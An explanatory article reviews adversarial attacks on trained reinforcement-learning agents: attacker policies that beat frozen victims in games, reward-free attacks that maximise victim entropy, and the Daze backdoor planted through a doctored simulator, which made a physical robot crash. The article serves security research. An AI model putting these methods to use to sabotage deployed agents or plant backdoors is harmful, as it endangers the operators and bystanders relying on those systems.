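# Attacking trained game-playing agents without access to their reward

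## What does it mean to attack a trained agent by playing against it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. It has produced very strong players of Go, poker and StarCraft II, and researchers have applied it to driving, negotiation and trading. An agent trained this way can have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. One way to find them is to train a second agent, the attacker, only to make the first agent, the victim, fail. The attacker acts in the same environment as the victim, moving pieces on the same board or a body in the same arena, and does not touch the victim's code or sensors. The policy it learns is called an adversarial policy. It is fitted to one victim and may be useless against anyone else.

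An attacker that learns after each game whether it won can easily train on that signal. A reward-free attacker lacks the signal and works from the victim's behaviour instead. Understanding what information this attacker loses and what it still has requires some vocabulary from reinforcement learning.

### Reinforcement learning

At each step the environment is in some state s, such as a board position, and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward r. In a board game the reward is usually zero until the last move, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The agent's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. If the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process.

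Training adjusts the policy to make the expected return as large as possible. The return is a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17 steps away. An agent that discounts rewards therefore prefers a quick win to a slow one. With γ = 0, it considers only the next reward.

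The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it goes on following its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows the policy after that. Many agents learn only the action values, with a neural network, and derive their moves from them. A greedy agent takes the action with the highest value. An epsilon-greedy agent does the same with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks an action at random, which keeps it exploring during training. A softmax agent gives every action some probability, and more to the better ones:

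π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. The temperature τ controls the spread. Near zero the agent is practically greedy, and at high temperatures it chooses almost evenly. Murphy compares epsilon-greedy and softmax choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. The table gives the probability of the better action, with greedy choice added.

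| Estimated values of the two actions | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Only the softmax column changes with how close the action values are. Someone who counts how often a softmax agent chooses each move therefore learns something about those values. Barring ties, a greedy agent always makes the same move in a given state, whether the alternatives are nearly as good or much worse.

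### Measuring how spread out a choice is

Entropy puts a number on the spread of a set of probabilities. Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, whose attacker tries to make its victim's choices as spread out as possible, use two versions of it. For action probabilities p₁, …, pₙ they are:

Shannon entropy: H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Rényi entropy of order 0.5: H = 2 ln Σ √pᵢ

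If a victim chooses among four moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the most likely move contributes 0.25 to the Shannon entropy and each of the others contributes 0.23, for a total of about 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). The Rényi entropy is twice the logarithm of the sum of the probabilities' square roots. Here the square roots are 0.837 and three times 0.316, which add up to 1.785 and give an entropy of about 1.16 nats. Both entropies reach their maximum of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when all four moves are equally likely, and are zero when the victim always chooses the same move.

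The square root increases small probabilities, so the Rényi entropy responds more strongly to moves the victim rarely makes. For move probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the Shannon entropy is 0.17 nats and the Rényi entropy is 0.50 nats.

Victim entropy is the Shannon entropy of the victim's policy in a given state, and it depends on how the victim turns action values into moves. In the last row of the table, the softmax agent has an entropy of 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two actions, while a greedy agent with the same action values has an entropy of zero.

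### Two players, one of them frozen

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley introduced the Markov game, which extends the Markov decision process to more than one decision maker. A Markov game between an attacker and a victim has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a reward function for each player (Rₐ for the attacker and Rᵥ for the victim), and a rule T(s′ | s, a, b) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the attacker does a and the victim does b. The game is zero-sum if Rₐ = −Rᵥ, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Board games with alternating turns also fit the definition, because waiting can be treated as the only action available to a player when it is the other player's turn.

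Learning in such a game is awkward when both sides learn. As Murphy notes, the other players' policies are part of what each agent experiences as its environment, and if those policies keep changing, so does the environment. Freezing the victim removes the difficulty. Let πᵥ(b | s) be the victim's fixed policy. The attacker then faces the transition rule

Tₐ(s′ | s, a) = Σ πᵥ(b | s) T(s′ | s, a, b)

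with the sum running over the victim's actions b. The victim has vanished into the dynamics. Suppose that in some state it goes left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and that blocking the left side stops it only when it goes left. For the attacker, "block left" is simply an action that works seven times in ten, no different in kind from a jump that clears a ditch seven times in ten. The attacker's reward absorbs the victim's actions in the same way, and what remains is an ordinary Markov decision process with one agent in it.

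Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) base their attack on this reduction in *Adversarial Policies*, the paper that started this line of research. They point out that the attacker cannot calculate Tₐ even if it knows the rules of the game perfectly, because Tₐ depends on the victim's action probabilities, which the attacker can't see. It therefore has to learn by playing against the victim. Ideally, it learns a best response, the policy that scores highest against this one opponent. They also argue that a frozen victim is realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems commonly validate a model and then stop changing it. *SUB-PLAY* (2024) states the same reduction for zero-sum games with several agents on each side, where each agent sees only part of the state.

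The formula assumes that the victim's action depends only on the current state, but many of the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked were recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next. The attacker cannot see that information, so its problem is only partially observed. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) proves that some small games have a fixed opponent with memory against which a learner's shortfall, compared with the best memoryless policy, can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The theorem is about specially built opponents, so it does not imply that a typical recurrent victim is hard to attack, and several recurrent victims in the 2019 experiments were not.

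### Other attacks on the same agents

*RoAd-RL* (2026), which presents a software library for robustness research, lists adversarial policy training in the same sentence as reward poisoning and manipulation of the environment, although these attacks require the attacker to have very different powers.

Some attacks require the adversary to be present during training, so that it can steer the agent towards a policy the adversary has chosen. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that interfering with training is not always feasible. Reward poisoning is one such attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes work in which altered rewards led a learning agent to adopt the attacker's preferred policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) notes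 that the reward does not directly affect how a policy performs once training is over. Despite the similar name, a reward-free attacker neither reads nor alters the victim's reward, and it meets the victim after training has ended.

The best-studied way to attack a trained agent is to alter its inputs. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues added small perturbations to the screen images that trained agents received in four Atari games. Agents trained with each of the three learning algorithms they tried were vulnerable, to different degrees. MIT Technology Review reports that changing a single pixel was enough to make a Pong player lose reliably. Gleave told the magazine, of these earlier attacks, "I'm a bit skeptical of them being a threat." The attacker must be able to alter the victim's observations directly, which nobody outside the system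 can do in most settings. A pedestrian can step in front of a car's camera but can't add noise to chosen pixels, and a trader can place orders that appear in a rival's data feed but can't rewrite the orders of third parties.

The term "adversarial policy" has since acquired other meanings. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it covers a network that outputs a disturbance to add to the victim's input. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks in which it is the behaviour that an attacker's altered inputs are meant to produce in the victim. Gleave and colleagues used the term for a policy that acts in the environment it shares with the victim, which is the meaning relevant to reward-free attacks.

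### The first adversarial policies

Behzadan and Munir had already tried a similar idea in driving, pitting autonomous vehicles against an adversarial car. But driving is partly cooperative, and in a cooperative game even an optimal policy may be exploitable. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games so that losing to an attacker would clearly show a flaw in the victim. A follow-up, *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022), adds that victims trained in zero-sum games should be harder to exploit because they have never learned to rely on another agent's cooperation.

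The games were contests between simulated robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and another humanoid tries to block it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In the two sumo games, one for humanoids and one for four-legged "ants", a robot wins if it is still standing after its opponent has fallen. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents, for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as long. They could play the victim as often as they liked but had no access to its network weights. They received a reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie.

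In You Shall Not Pass, the best attacker from five training runs, playing the blocker, won 86% of games, while the normal opponent, which had trained for the task, won 47%. The attacker never stood up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. Attackers also did well in Kick and Defend, again without standing. In humanoid sumo, a robot that falls loses at once, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did. In ant sumo, the method mostly failed.

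A high win rate does not by itself show that the attacker wins by confusing the victim. The best evidence comes from blinding the victim. Gleave and colleagues replaced the victim's view of its opponent's position with a constant, without changing the attacker. In You Shall Not Pass, where the victim is a runner, the attacker had been winning 86% of games, but the blinded runner won 99% of games against it. Blinding did not help the runner in general, since the normal opponent's win rate against it rose from 47% to 78%. The attacker had therefore been winning through what the runner observed, and hardly at all by physically blocking it.

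Another possibility is that the victims play badly whenever an opponent behaves strangely. Gleave and colleagues tested this with an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. Each won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, so strange behavior alone was not enough to beat the victims in those games. In Kick and Defend they won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so the results from that game are weaker evidence of the attacker's skill.

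The paper also examined activations in the victims' networks. A statistical model, fitted to games against a normal opponent, rated the activations that attackers produced as very unlikely. This is weaker evidence than the blinding test, because the random opponent produced activations almost as unlikely and still lost nearly every game outside Kick and Defend. Unusual activations therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The paper's explanation for the failure in ant sumo is also open to doubt. It suggests that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of what the victim observes, and the opponent's joints supply 24 numbers in humanoid sumo against 15 in ant sumo. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple than a two-legged one, and the comparison does not separate the two explanations.

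Retraining the runner against its attacker cut that attacker's win rate to around 10%. When Gleave and colleagues ran the attack again on the retrained runner, they got a new attacker that won at least as often as the old one had before the retraining. The new attacker won differently, by lying down where the runner would trip over it, which suggests that the retraining had fixed the original weakness. A runner retrained on the attacker alone also lost its skill against the normal opponent. Retraining against both opponents mostly avoided this, but the normal opponent still won 57% of games, up from 48%.

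Self-play was supposed to make these victims robust, but the attackers showed that it had left large weaknesses, and later work found similar ones even in superhuman Go programs. Gleave and colleagues hid the victim's weights from the attackers but gave them the result of every game. This helped the attackers a great deal, because in a zero-sum game the result is in effect the victim's own reward with the sign reversed.

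## What does an attacker without the reward still know?

Research on these attacks uses "reward-free" in at least four senses, and an attack that is reward-free in one sense may still rely heavily on reward in another.

In the mildest version of this restriction, the attacker can't see the reward that the victim learned from. Developers often add shaping terms, small extra rewards for partial progress, which an outsider would have trouble guessing. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, argue that a deployed agent uses neither its training reward nor its value function, so a realistic attacker should have access to neither. Their attacker instead gets a yes-or-no signal for whether the victim completed its task or won the game. Gleave and colleagues also trained their attackers on game results, and those attackers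 never saw the extra, more frequent reward that the victims had received early in training.

Withholding the result of the game as well as the reward is much stricter. In the main experiment of Fujimoto and colleagues, the attacker never finds out whether it won or lost, so it has to learn from what the victim did in each position.

In the reward-free exploration framework, which Chi Jin and colleagues introduced in 2020, an agent first collects data without any reward. Someone then supplies a reward function, and the agent computes a policy from the data it already has. If the data cover the environment well enough, then for any reward function the computed policy will, with high probability, come within a chosen margin of the best one. Fujimoto and colleagues use this framework, so their attacker explores without a reward. One of their comparison attackers does too, but it then learns from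 wins and losses, which their own attacker does not.

Finally, some researchers call an attack reward-free if it corrupts a victim's training without reading or changing the victim's reward.

### A backdoor that leaves the reward alone

*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, called Daze. The adversary is a developer who releases a doctored simulator, and the victim is whoever trains an agent on it. Many simulators receive only the agent's actions and return only the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward, so the adversary can't see or change it.

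Daze plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the agent take an action of the adversary's choosing whenever it sees a certain trigger. It works as follows:

1. On a small fraction of steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state it shows the agent. In the Atari games, this was a checkerboard pattern in the corner of the screen.
2. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and shows the same state again. No time passes in the game, so the agent loses nothing.
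3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for several steps and carries out random actions instead.

Random actions usually lead to low rewards, so the agent learns to take the target action when it sees the trigger. Rathbun and colleagues assume that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy. Under this assumption, they prove that every optimal policy in the doctored simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and is also optimal for the original task. So the user would notice nothing wrong until someone showed the agent the trigger.

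With triggers on 1% of steps, agents attacked with Daze in three simulated robot tasks took the target action 92% to 99% of the time when they saw the trigger. Two older attacks that read and alter rewards reached at most 66%, but they were designed for games with a short list of possible actions, and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to the robot tasks. In four Atari games, where the older attacks needed no adapting, Daze succeeded 98% to nearly 100% of the time and the best older attack always succeeded. The Atari comparison is fairer, and it suggests that an attacker loses little without access to the reward. The backdoor also worked on physical robots, one of which accelerated into an intersection and crashed.

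Daze attacks an agent during training, which is a different problem from beating one that is already trained. The Daze adversary never sees the reward but still depends on it, because the agent learns the backdoor by pursuing reward. The adversary also controls how the whole environment responds, while an opponent in a game controls only its own moves. Finally, Daze creates a new weakness, whereas an adversarial policy must find an existing one. Daze's success is therefore no evidence that an attacker can beat a trained agent by watching it.

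### From the full reward to nothing

Attackers differ widely in what they can see of a trained victim, and some see its reward. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* (2019), the adversary observes the victim's reward at every step and alters what the victim sees. In *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, Guo, Wu and colleagues drop the assumption that the game is zero-sum, so their attacker has to pursue both a high reward for itself and a low one for the victim.

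The value function reveals nearly as much. Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop paper that preceded their paper on reward-free attacks, imagine a designer who has no access to the environment's reward function but wants to build an agent that impedes a well-trained victim. The agent they build minimizes the victim's value over time. They conclude that finding weaknesses in a trained agent does not require direct access to the rewards. That is true, but an attacker who can read an accurate value function can calculate the rewards from it. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows, so

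expected reward = V(s) − γ × expected V(s′)

where s′ is the next state. Suppose γ is 0.9. If the victim's value rises from 0.9 to 1 after a move, that move earned 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the value is 1 before the last move and 0 once the game is over, the last move earned 1. A neural network's value estimates are imperfect, so in practice the calculation gives only approximate rewards. Still, an attacker with the value function has lost very little.

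The victim's action probabilities contain no direct information about success, and its actions contain less still, since each action is one draw from those probabilities. Most attackers who watch actions have something else to guide them:

- Wu, Guo and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a copy of the victim by imitation, according to Zheng and colleagues, and use it to decide when to attack.
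- *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) also builds a copy, but the attacker keeps a reward of its own.
- Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, predict how the victims will respond to the attacker.
- Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reward the attacker for visible damage and delay.
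- *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attacker whose rewards are tailored to the victim through repeated interaction.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only 20 recorded episodes of safe behavior, which don't have to come from the victim. But the attacker also practices in a copy of the task, where it receives the task's reward, so it knows what the victim is supposed to do even though it lacks information about the victim.

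The table orders the attacks by the most revealing thing each attacker sees of its victim.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | What the attacker does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation* | reads the reward at each step and alters the victim's inputs |
| Reward | Guo and colleagues | seeks a high reward for itself and a low one for the victim |
| Reward, but only as a final result | Gleave and colleagues | learns from wins and losses |
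| Reward, but only as a final result | Zheng and colleagues | learns from the victim's success or failure and seeks out unfamiliar states |
| Value function | Fujimoto and colleagues, antagonistic value agent | moves to states that the victim values less |
| Action probabilities | Fujimoto and colleagues, first experiments | raises victim entropy |
| Actions | Fujimoto and colleagues, main experiment | raises empirical victim entropy |
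| Actions | Wu and colleagues | imitates the victim to time its attack |
| Actions | *Imitating Opponent to Win* | imitates the victim while pursuing its own reward |
| Actions | Li and colleagues | steers the victims towards harmful actions |
| Actions | Peng and colleagues | causes damage and delay |
| Actions | *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* | pursues rewards tailored to the victim |
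| Actions | Fan and colleagues | infers safety limits from recordings and alters the victim's inputs |
| Actions, during training | Rathbun and colleagues | punishes the wrong response to a trigger |
| Observations | *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Misalign attack | makes teammates' views of the environment disagree |
| Nothing | *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hadamard attack | adds a fixed pattern of disturbances to the victims' inputs |

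An attacker can know less without being weaker overall. The two attackers at the bottom of the table know the least, but both can write directly to the victims' inputs, which no ordinary opponent can do. Even the Hadamard attacker, which reads nothing from the victims while they run, knows how many agents there are, how many numbers each one observes and the range of those numbers.

Of the attackers that watch actions and then play against a victim that has finished training, the one in Fujimoto and colleagues' main experiment has the least information. It has no task score from the victim, the rules or a copy of the environment.

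### What the 2021 attacker wants, knows and can do

Fujimoto and colleagues model the contest as a two-player Markov game in which only the victim has a reward function. The attacker aims to lower the victim's expected return or to cause "negative side-effects", such as games that take many more moves than they should.

The attacker sees the full state of the game at every turn and records the victim's action. It does not see the victim's reward, value function or action probabilities. It can act only as a player in the game, but it can play a great deal. In the board games, it gathered 100,000 state transitions and a million victim actions. The victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker trains.

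Seeing the full state matters because the attacker estimates the victim's uncertainty by counting the actions it takes in each state. If the victim held cards that the attacker couldn't see, two different situations would look the same to the attacker. A victim that always bets with one hand and always folds with another would then seem to choose at random. Fujimoto and colleagues list the assumption of perfect information among the limitations of their experiments. The fixed policy also matters, because older counts would be misleading if the victim kept learning.

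Several of the experiments give the attacker more than this threat model allows. The antagonistic value agent reads the victim's value function, and the paper calls it a type of "cheater", included for comparison. In the first set of board-game experiments and in the cooperative environment, the attacker that maximizes victim entropy receives the victim's action probabilities. The paper treats these experiments as showing what an attacker could do after watching the victim for long enough.

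That argument is incomplete for the board games. The attacker's probabilities come from applying a softmax to the victim's action values, but the paper's appendix describes the agents as epsilon-greedy. An attacker can't tell from an epsilon-greedy victim's moves how close in value the other actions were to the chosen one, so watching for longer would not reveal the softmax probabilities. Only the last set of board-game experiments, on Breakthrough and Havannah, tests an attacker that sees nothing but states and actions.

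### When is the victim's goal really unknown?

The motivation for studying these attacks comes from outside board games. In a 2021 workshop abstract, Fujimoto and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to disrupt autonomous vehicles or delivery drones "without knowing the victim's precise goals or reward function". In the full paper, they refer more generally to a victim whose motivations are unknown.

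Board games are an odd place to test attacks that don't use the reward. In Breakthrough, a player wins by getting a piece to the far side of the board, so anyone who knows the rules can tell from the final position who won. A real attacker would have no reason to ignore the result. Fujimoto and colleagues used the results to train a comparison attacker and to measure win rates, so withholding them from the main attacker is an artificial handicap.

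Hiding the goal from the attacker is still useful in a board-game experiment, because researchers can use the game's undisputed result to check whether the attacker did harm anyway. In a task whose goal really was hidden, they would struggle to tell whether the attack had worked. Board games can therefore show that an attacker can learn something harmful from behavior alone, but not that anyone would need to attack a board-game player this way.

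Driving is closer to the intended case. Peng and colleagues note that systems with many parties are often not zero-sum, and that the victims' rewards in them are often private. In one of their examples, an attacker wants cars of a particular brand to crash, for commercial advantage. The attacker does not know how the manufacturer weighed speed against comfort or caution, but it knows that a crash is a failure and can see when one happens.

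Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker has no access to the victims' rewards, but their attacker knows what the victims are trying to do, so it doesn't need the exact reward formula. In one of their tasks, ten small robots must gather in one place, and the attacker earns reward for keeping them apart. In their StarCraft II battles, it earns reward when its own side takes losses.

A delivery drone's goal is harder to infer. An observer who doesn't know where the drone is going can't tell a successful diversion from a planned stop, though someone who watched many flights could probably work out the usual destinations. In financial trading, the goal might stay hidden for a long time. A rival can see some of a trading agent's orders but usually not the rest of its holdings, and a trade that loses money may be meant to offset a risk elsewhere. The rival could watch for months without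 learning which trades the agent's owner would count as failures.

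## How can watching a victim's moves be turned into an attack?

When the victim is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, and a reward-free attacker lacks only a quantity to maximize. Fujimoto and colleagues use the victim entropy H(s) as the attacker's reward in each state s. They present this as a heuristic. A victim with no clearly best move may well be in difficulty, though that depends on the game.

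An attacker that sees only the victim's moves has to estimate H(s) from them. The 2021 algorithm does this in three phases. The attacker first learns to explore the game, then plays the victim and records its moves, and finally learns an attack from those records without playing more games.

### Learning to explore

In the first phase, the attacker plays against the victim and learns by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the action values. The attacker's policy is the softmax of those values. Its reward in each state is the Rényi entropy of order 0.5 of that policy, so it gets a higher reward when it spreads its choices more evenly. The entropy is zero once the game is over.

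Besides making the attacker play at random, this reward makes it prefer moves that keep the game going, because it maximizes a sum over the whole game. If the attacker must choose between a move that ends the game and one that continues it, and the second has an action value higher by 2, it continues with probability 0.88 at a temperature of 1. This probability is the same whether the other move would have won or lost, which may partly explain why the attacker won fewer than 1% of the games it later recorded.

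Fujimoto and colleagues take the fact that games grew longer during this training as evidence that the attacker was exploring adequately. But the attacker is rewarded directly for longer games, so games would lengthen even if it kept passing through similar positions. The number of distinct positions it reached would have been better evidence.

### Counting the victim's moves

In the second phase, the attacker uses the policy it has just learned to play against the victim and keeps two records. The first is a list of 100,000 transitions, each giving a state, the attacker's action and the next state. The second is a table of how many times the victim makes each legal move in each state. The attacker stops counting after a million moves.

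Dividing each counter by the total for its state gives the victim's empirical move probabilities, and the entropy of these probabilities is the empirical victim entropy. The board-game attacker uses the Rényi version. The table shows what it would record for a state where the victim has four legal moves.

| Times the victim chose each move | Shannon entropy | Rényi entropy of order 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
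| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 0.94 | 1.16 |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

A state that the attacker has seen only once always scores zero, whatever the victim's true policy, because the one recorded move has an empirical probability of 1. A state where the victim made the same move all fifty times also scores zero. The attacker earns the same reward in both cases, even though fifty identical moves are good evidence that the victim is predictable and a single move is no evidence.

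Even in a record of a million moves, many states probably appear only once. Suppose the victim makes 20 moves per game, so that a million moves come from 50,000 games. The attacker sees the victim's first position very often. But if the attacker chooses uniformly at random among 20 moves each turn, there are 160,000 possible sequences for its first four moves, more than three per game, even if the victim never varies its replies. Some of these sequences lead to the same position, but the attacker would still see many later positions only once. Fujimoto and colleagues do not report how their million observations were distributed over states.

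### Learning from the records

In the third phase the attacker stops playing. It labels each stored transition with a reward from the table and trains a new network on the stored data alone, which is called offline or batch learning. Each update moves the estimated value of an action towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward from the table, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions available there. Because the rewards come in only at this stage, Fujimoto and colleagues could also train comparison attackers on wins and losses and on random numbers.

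The pseudocode defines the reward in state s as the entropy of the victim's recorded moves in s. In a board game with alternating turns, the victim replies in the position that the attacker's move creates. The natural reading is that the attacker's reward for a move is the entropy of the victim's recorded replies to it, although this is not explicit in the pseudocode.

States that did not occur in the second phase get a reward of −1, which is lower than any entropy. Fujimoto and colleagues chose this value so that the attacker would learn to avoid positions it had not explored. It is unclear how often the penalty applied. If the attacker stored its transitions during the same games in which it counted moves, nearly every position in the stored data has an entry in the table, and the only exceptions would be positions where the victim had no move to make. A move that the attacker never tried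 in a given position is not in the data, so it brings neither a reward nor a penalty. The maximum in the update still includes the network's estimate of that move's value, and nothing in the data can correct an estimate that is too high. Batch-constrained Q-learning, which keeps the learner close to actions found in the data, was designed for this problem. Fujimoto and colleagues mention it as an option but describe their experiments as using an offline version of ordinary deep Q-learning.

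The attacker that learns from victim entropy also discounts future rewards more heavily. Its discount factor is 0.5, compared with 0.9 for the attackers that learn from game results or random rewards. One nat of victim entropy four steps ahead counts as 0.06 nats at 0.5, but would count as 0.66 at 0.9. Fujimoto and colleagues give no reason for the difference.

### Why small counts give low scores

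Empirical entropy underestimates the true entropy on average, and the error is larger with fewer observations. If a victim chooses evenly between two moves, its true Shannon entropy is 0.69 nats. After two observations, there is a 50% chance that the attacker has seen both moves, which gives an estimate of 0.69, and a 50% chance that it has seen the same move twice, which gives an estimate of zero. The average estimate is therefore 0.35. After four observations, it rises to 0.54. No estimate can exceed 0.69 in this example, so there are no overestimates to offset the low ones.

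The same thing happens with any policy. As *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) proves in a few lines, the cause is that −p ln p is a concave function of p, meaning that its graph bends downwards. Averaging a concave function over noisy estimates of p gives less than applying it to the true p. For a victim with K possible moves and N observations, the shortfall in Shannon entropy is about

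(K − 1)/(2N)

when N is large. With 20 moves and 100 observations, it is about 0.1 nats, which is small next to the maximum of ln 20, or 3.00. With one observation the formula gives 9.5, which is impossible, and the true shortfall is the whole of the victim's entropy. An estimate from N observations can never exceed ln N, so five observations give at most 1.61 nats.

The size of the error depends on how often the attacker has visited a state, so the attacker is partly rewarded for reaching familiar positions. Suppose the victim chooses evenly among 20 moves in each of two positions. If the attacker has seen one position 100 times and the other twice, their Shannon scores will average about 2.9 and 0.66. The attacker will prefer the first, although the victim is equally uncertain in both.

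Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is also too low on average, since the square root and the logarithm are concave too. It is harder to estimate than Shannon entropy because rare moves contribute so much to it, and a short record is likely to miss them. Acharya, Orlitsky and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions*, showed that at order 0.5 the number of observations that plain counting needs grows with the square of the number of possible moves. Wang (2026), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation*, has since determined how well any method can do. To estimate the entropy of a choice among K moves to within an error η, the required number of observations grows as

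K²/(η² ln K) for Rényi entropy of order 0.5

K/(η ln K) + (ln K)²/η² for Shannon entropy

For 20 moves and an error of 0.1, these come to about 13,000 and 960 observations per state, ignoring constant factors that the theory leaves open. At the higher figure, a million observations would be enough for about 75 states. Both figures assume the hardest possible policies, and the attacker only needs to rank positions roughly correctly. Still, with so few observations per state, the attacker would have had an easier task using Shannon entropy.

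Statistical corrections for this error exist, but they do not help in states the attacker has rarely observed, where it needs them most. The best-known correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (K − 1)/(2N) to the Shannon estimate, where K is the number of legal moves and N is the number of observations. An attacker who knows the rules knows K and could use this correction, but for a state with 20 legal moves and a single observation, the corrected score would be 9.5, more than three times the maximum. A variant described in *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* (2025) replaces K with the number of different moves observed, which is 1 after a single observation, so the correction is zero. According to *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014), plain counting is reliable in the worst case only if the observations far outnumber the possible moves. The 2021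 attacker uses plain counts with no minimum number of observations.

Fujimoto and colleagues offer a proof that counting works in the long run. Under their Theorem 2, some algorithm can estimate the victim entropy to within any chosen threshold in every state that an attacker can reach by moving at random. This is correct for a finite game, because random play, repeated for long enough, visits every such state as often as needed, and the observed frequencies of the victim's moves approach the true probabilities.

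The algorithm in the proof can stop too early. It stores the current and previous entropy estimates for each state, and stops when the sum of the differences between them over all states falls below the threshold. An unvisited state contributes a difference equal to the threshold, so the algorithm cannot stop until it has visited every state. But after one visit to a state, both estimates are zero, and so is their difference. The algorithm can therefore finish with an entropy estimate of zero for a state in which the victim chooses evenly among 20 moves. Requiring enough visits to each state would repair the proof.

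### A victim that always makes the same move

If the victim is greedy, every state in the table scores zero, and this time the estimate is correct. All recorded positions earn the attacker the same reward, so it has no reason to prefer one over another. It can learn only from the −1 penalty, which at most trains it to stay among positions it has recorded.

The victims in the 2021 board games may have been close to this case. They were epsilon-greedy. The appendix explains that ε has to be zero when evaluating agents during training, but it does not give ε for the games in which the attacker counted moves. If ε was zero, the counts recorded only which positions the attacker had seen.

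If ε was above zero, the victim's entropy in a state depended only on the number of legal moves. With n legal moves and no ties, an epsilon-greedy victim makes its preferred move with probability 1 − ε + ε/n and each of the others with probability ε/n. For ε = 0.1, the Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is 1.23 nats with 10 legal moves and 1.66 nats with 20, whether the victim is winning or losing. An attacker with perfect estimates would therefore steer towards positions where the victim had more legal moves.

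Its actual estimates would be much rougher. With 20 legal moves, the victim makes its preferred move 90.5% of the time, so there is a 37% chance that ten observations all show the same move, in which case the state scores zero. The attacker's success at Breakthrough is puzzling given such an uninformative reward.

### How much data is enough for any reward?

Fujimoto and colleagues rely on the theory of reward-free exploration, which is about a single agent but applies here because the frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment. For an environment with S states, A actions, L steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the question is how many episodes an agent must record to come within δ of the best expected return for any reward function.

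In Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, the agent explores by setting itself temporary goals:

1. For every state and every step of the episode, it uses a standard learning algorithm to find policies that reach that state at that step.
2. It records episodes while choosing at random among all the policies it has found.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities from the recorded episodes.
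4. When it receives a reward function, it plans with the estimated probabilities.

The agent can neglect states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they have almost no effect on the expected return.

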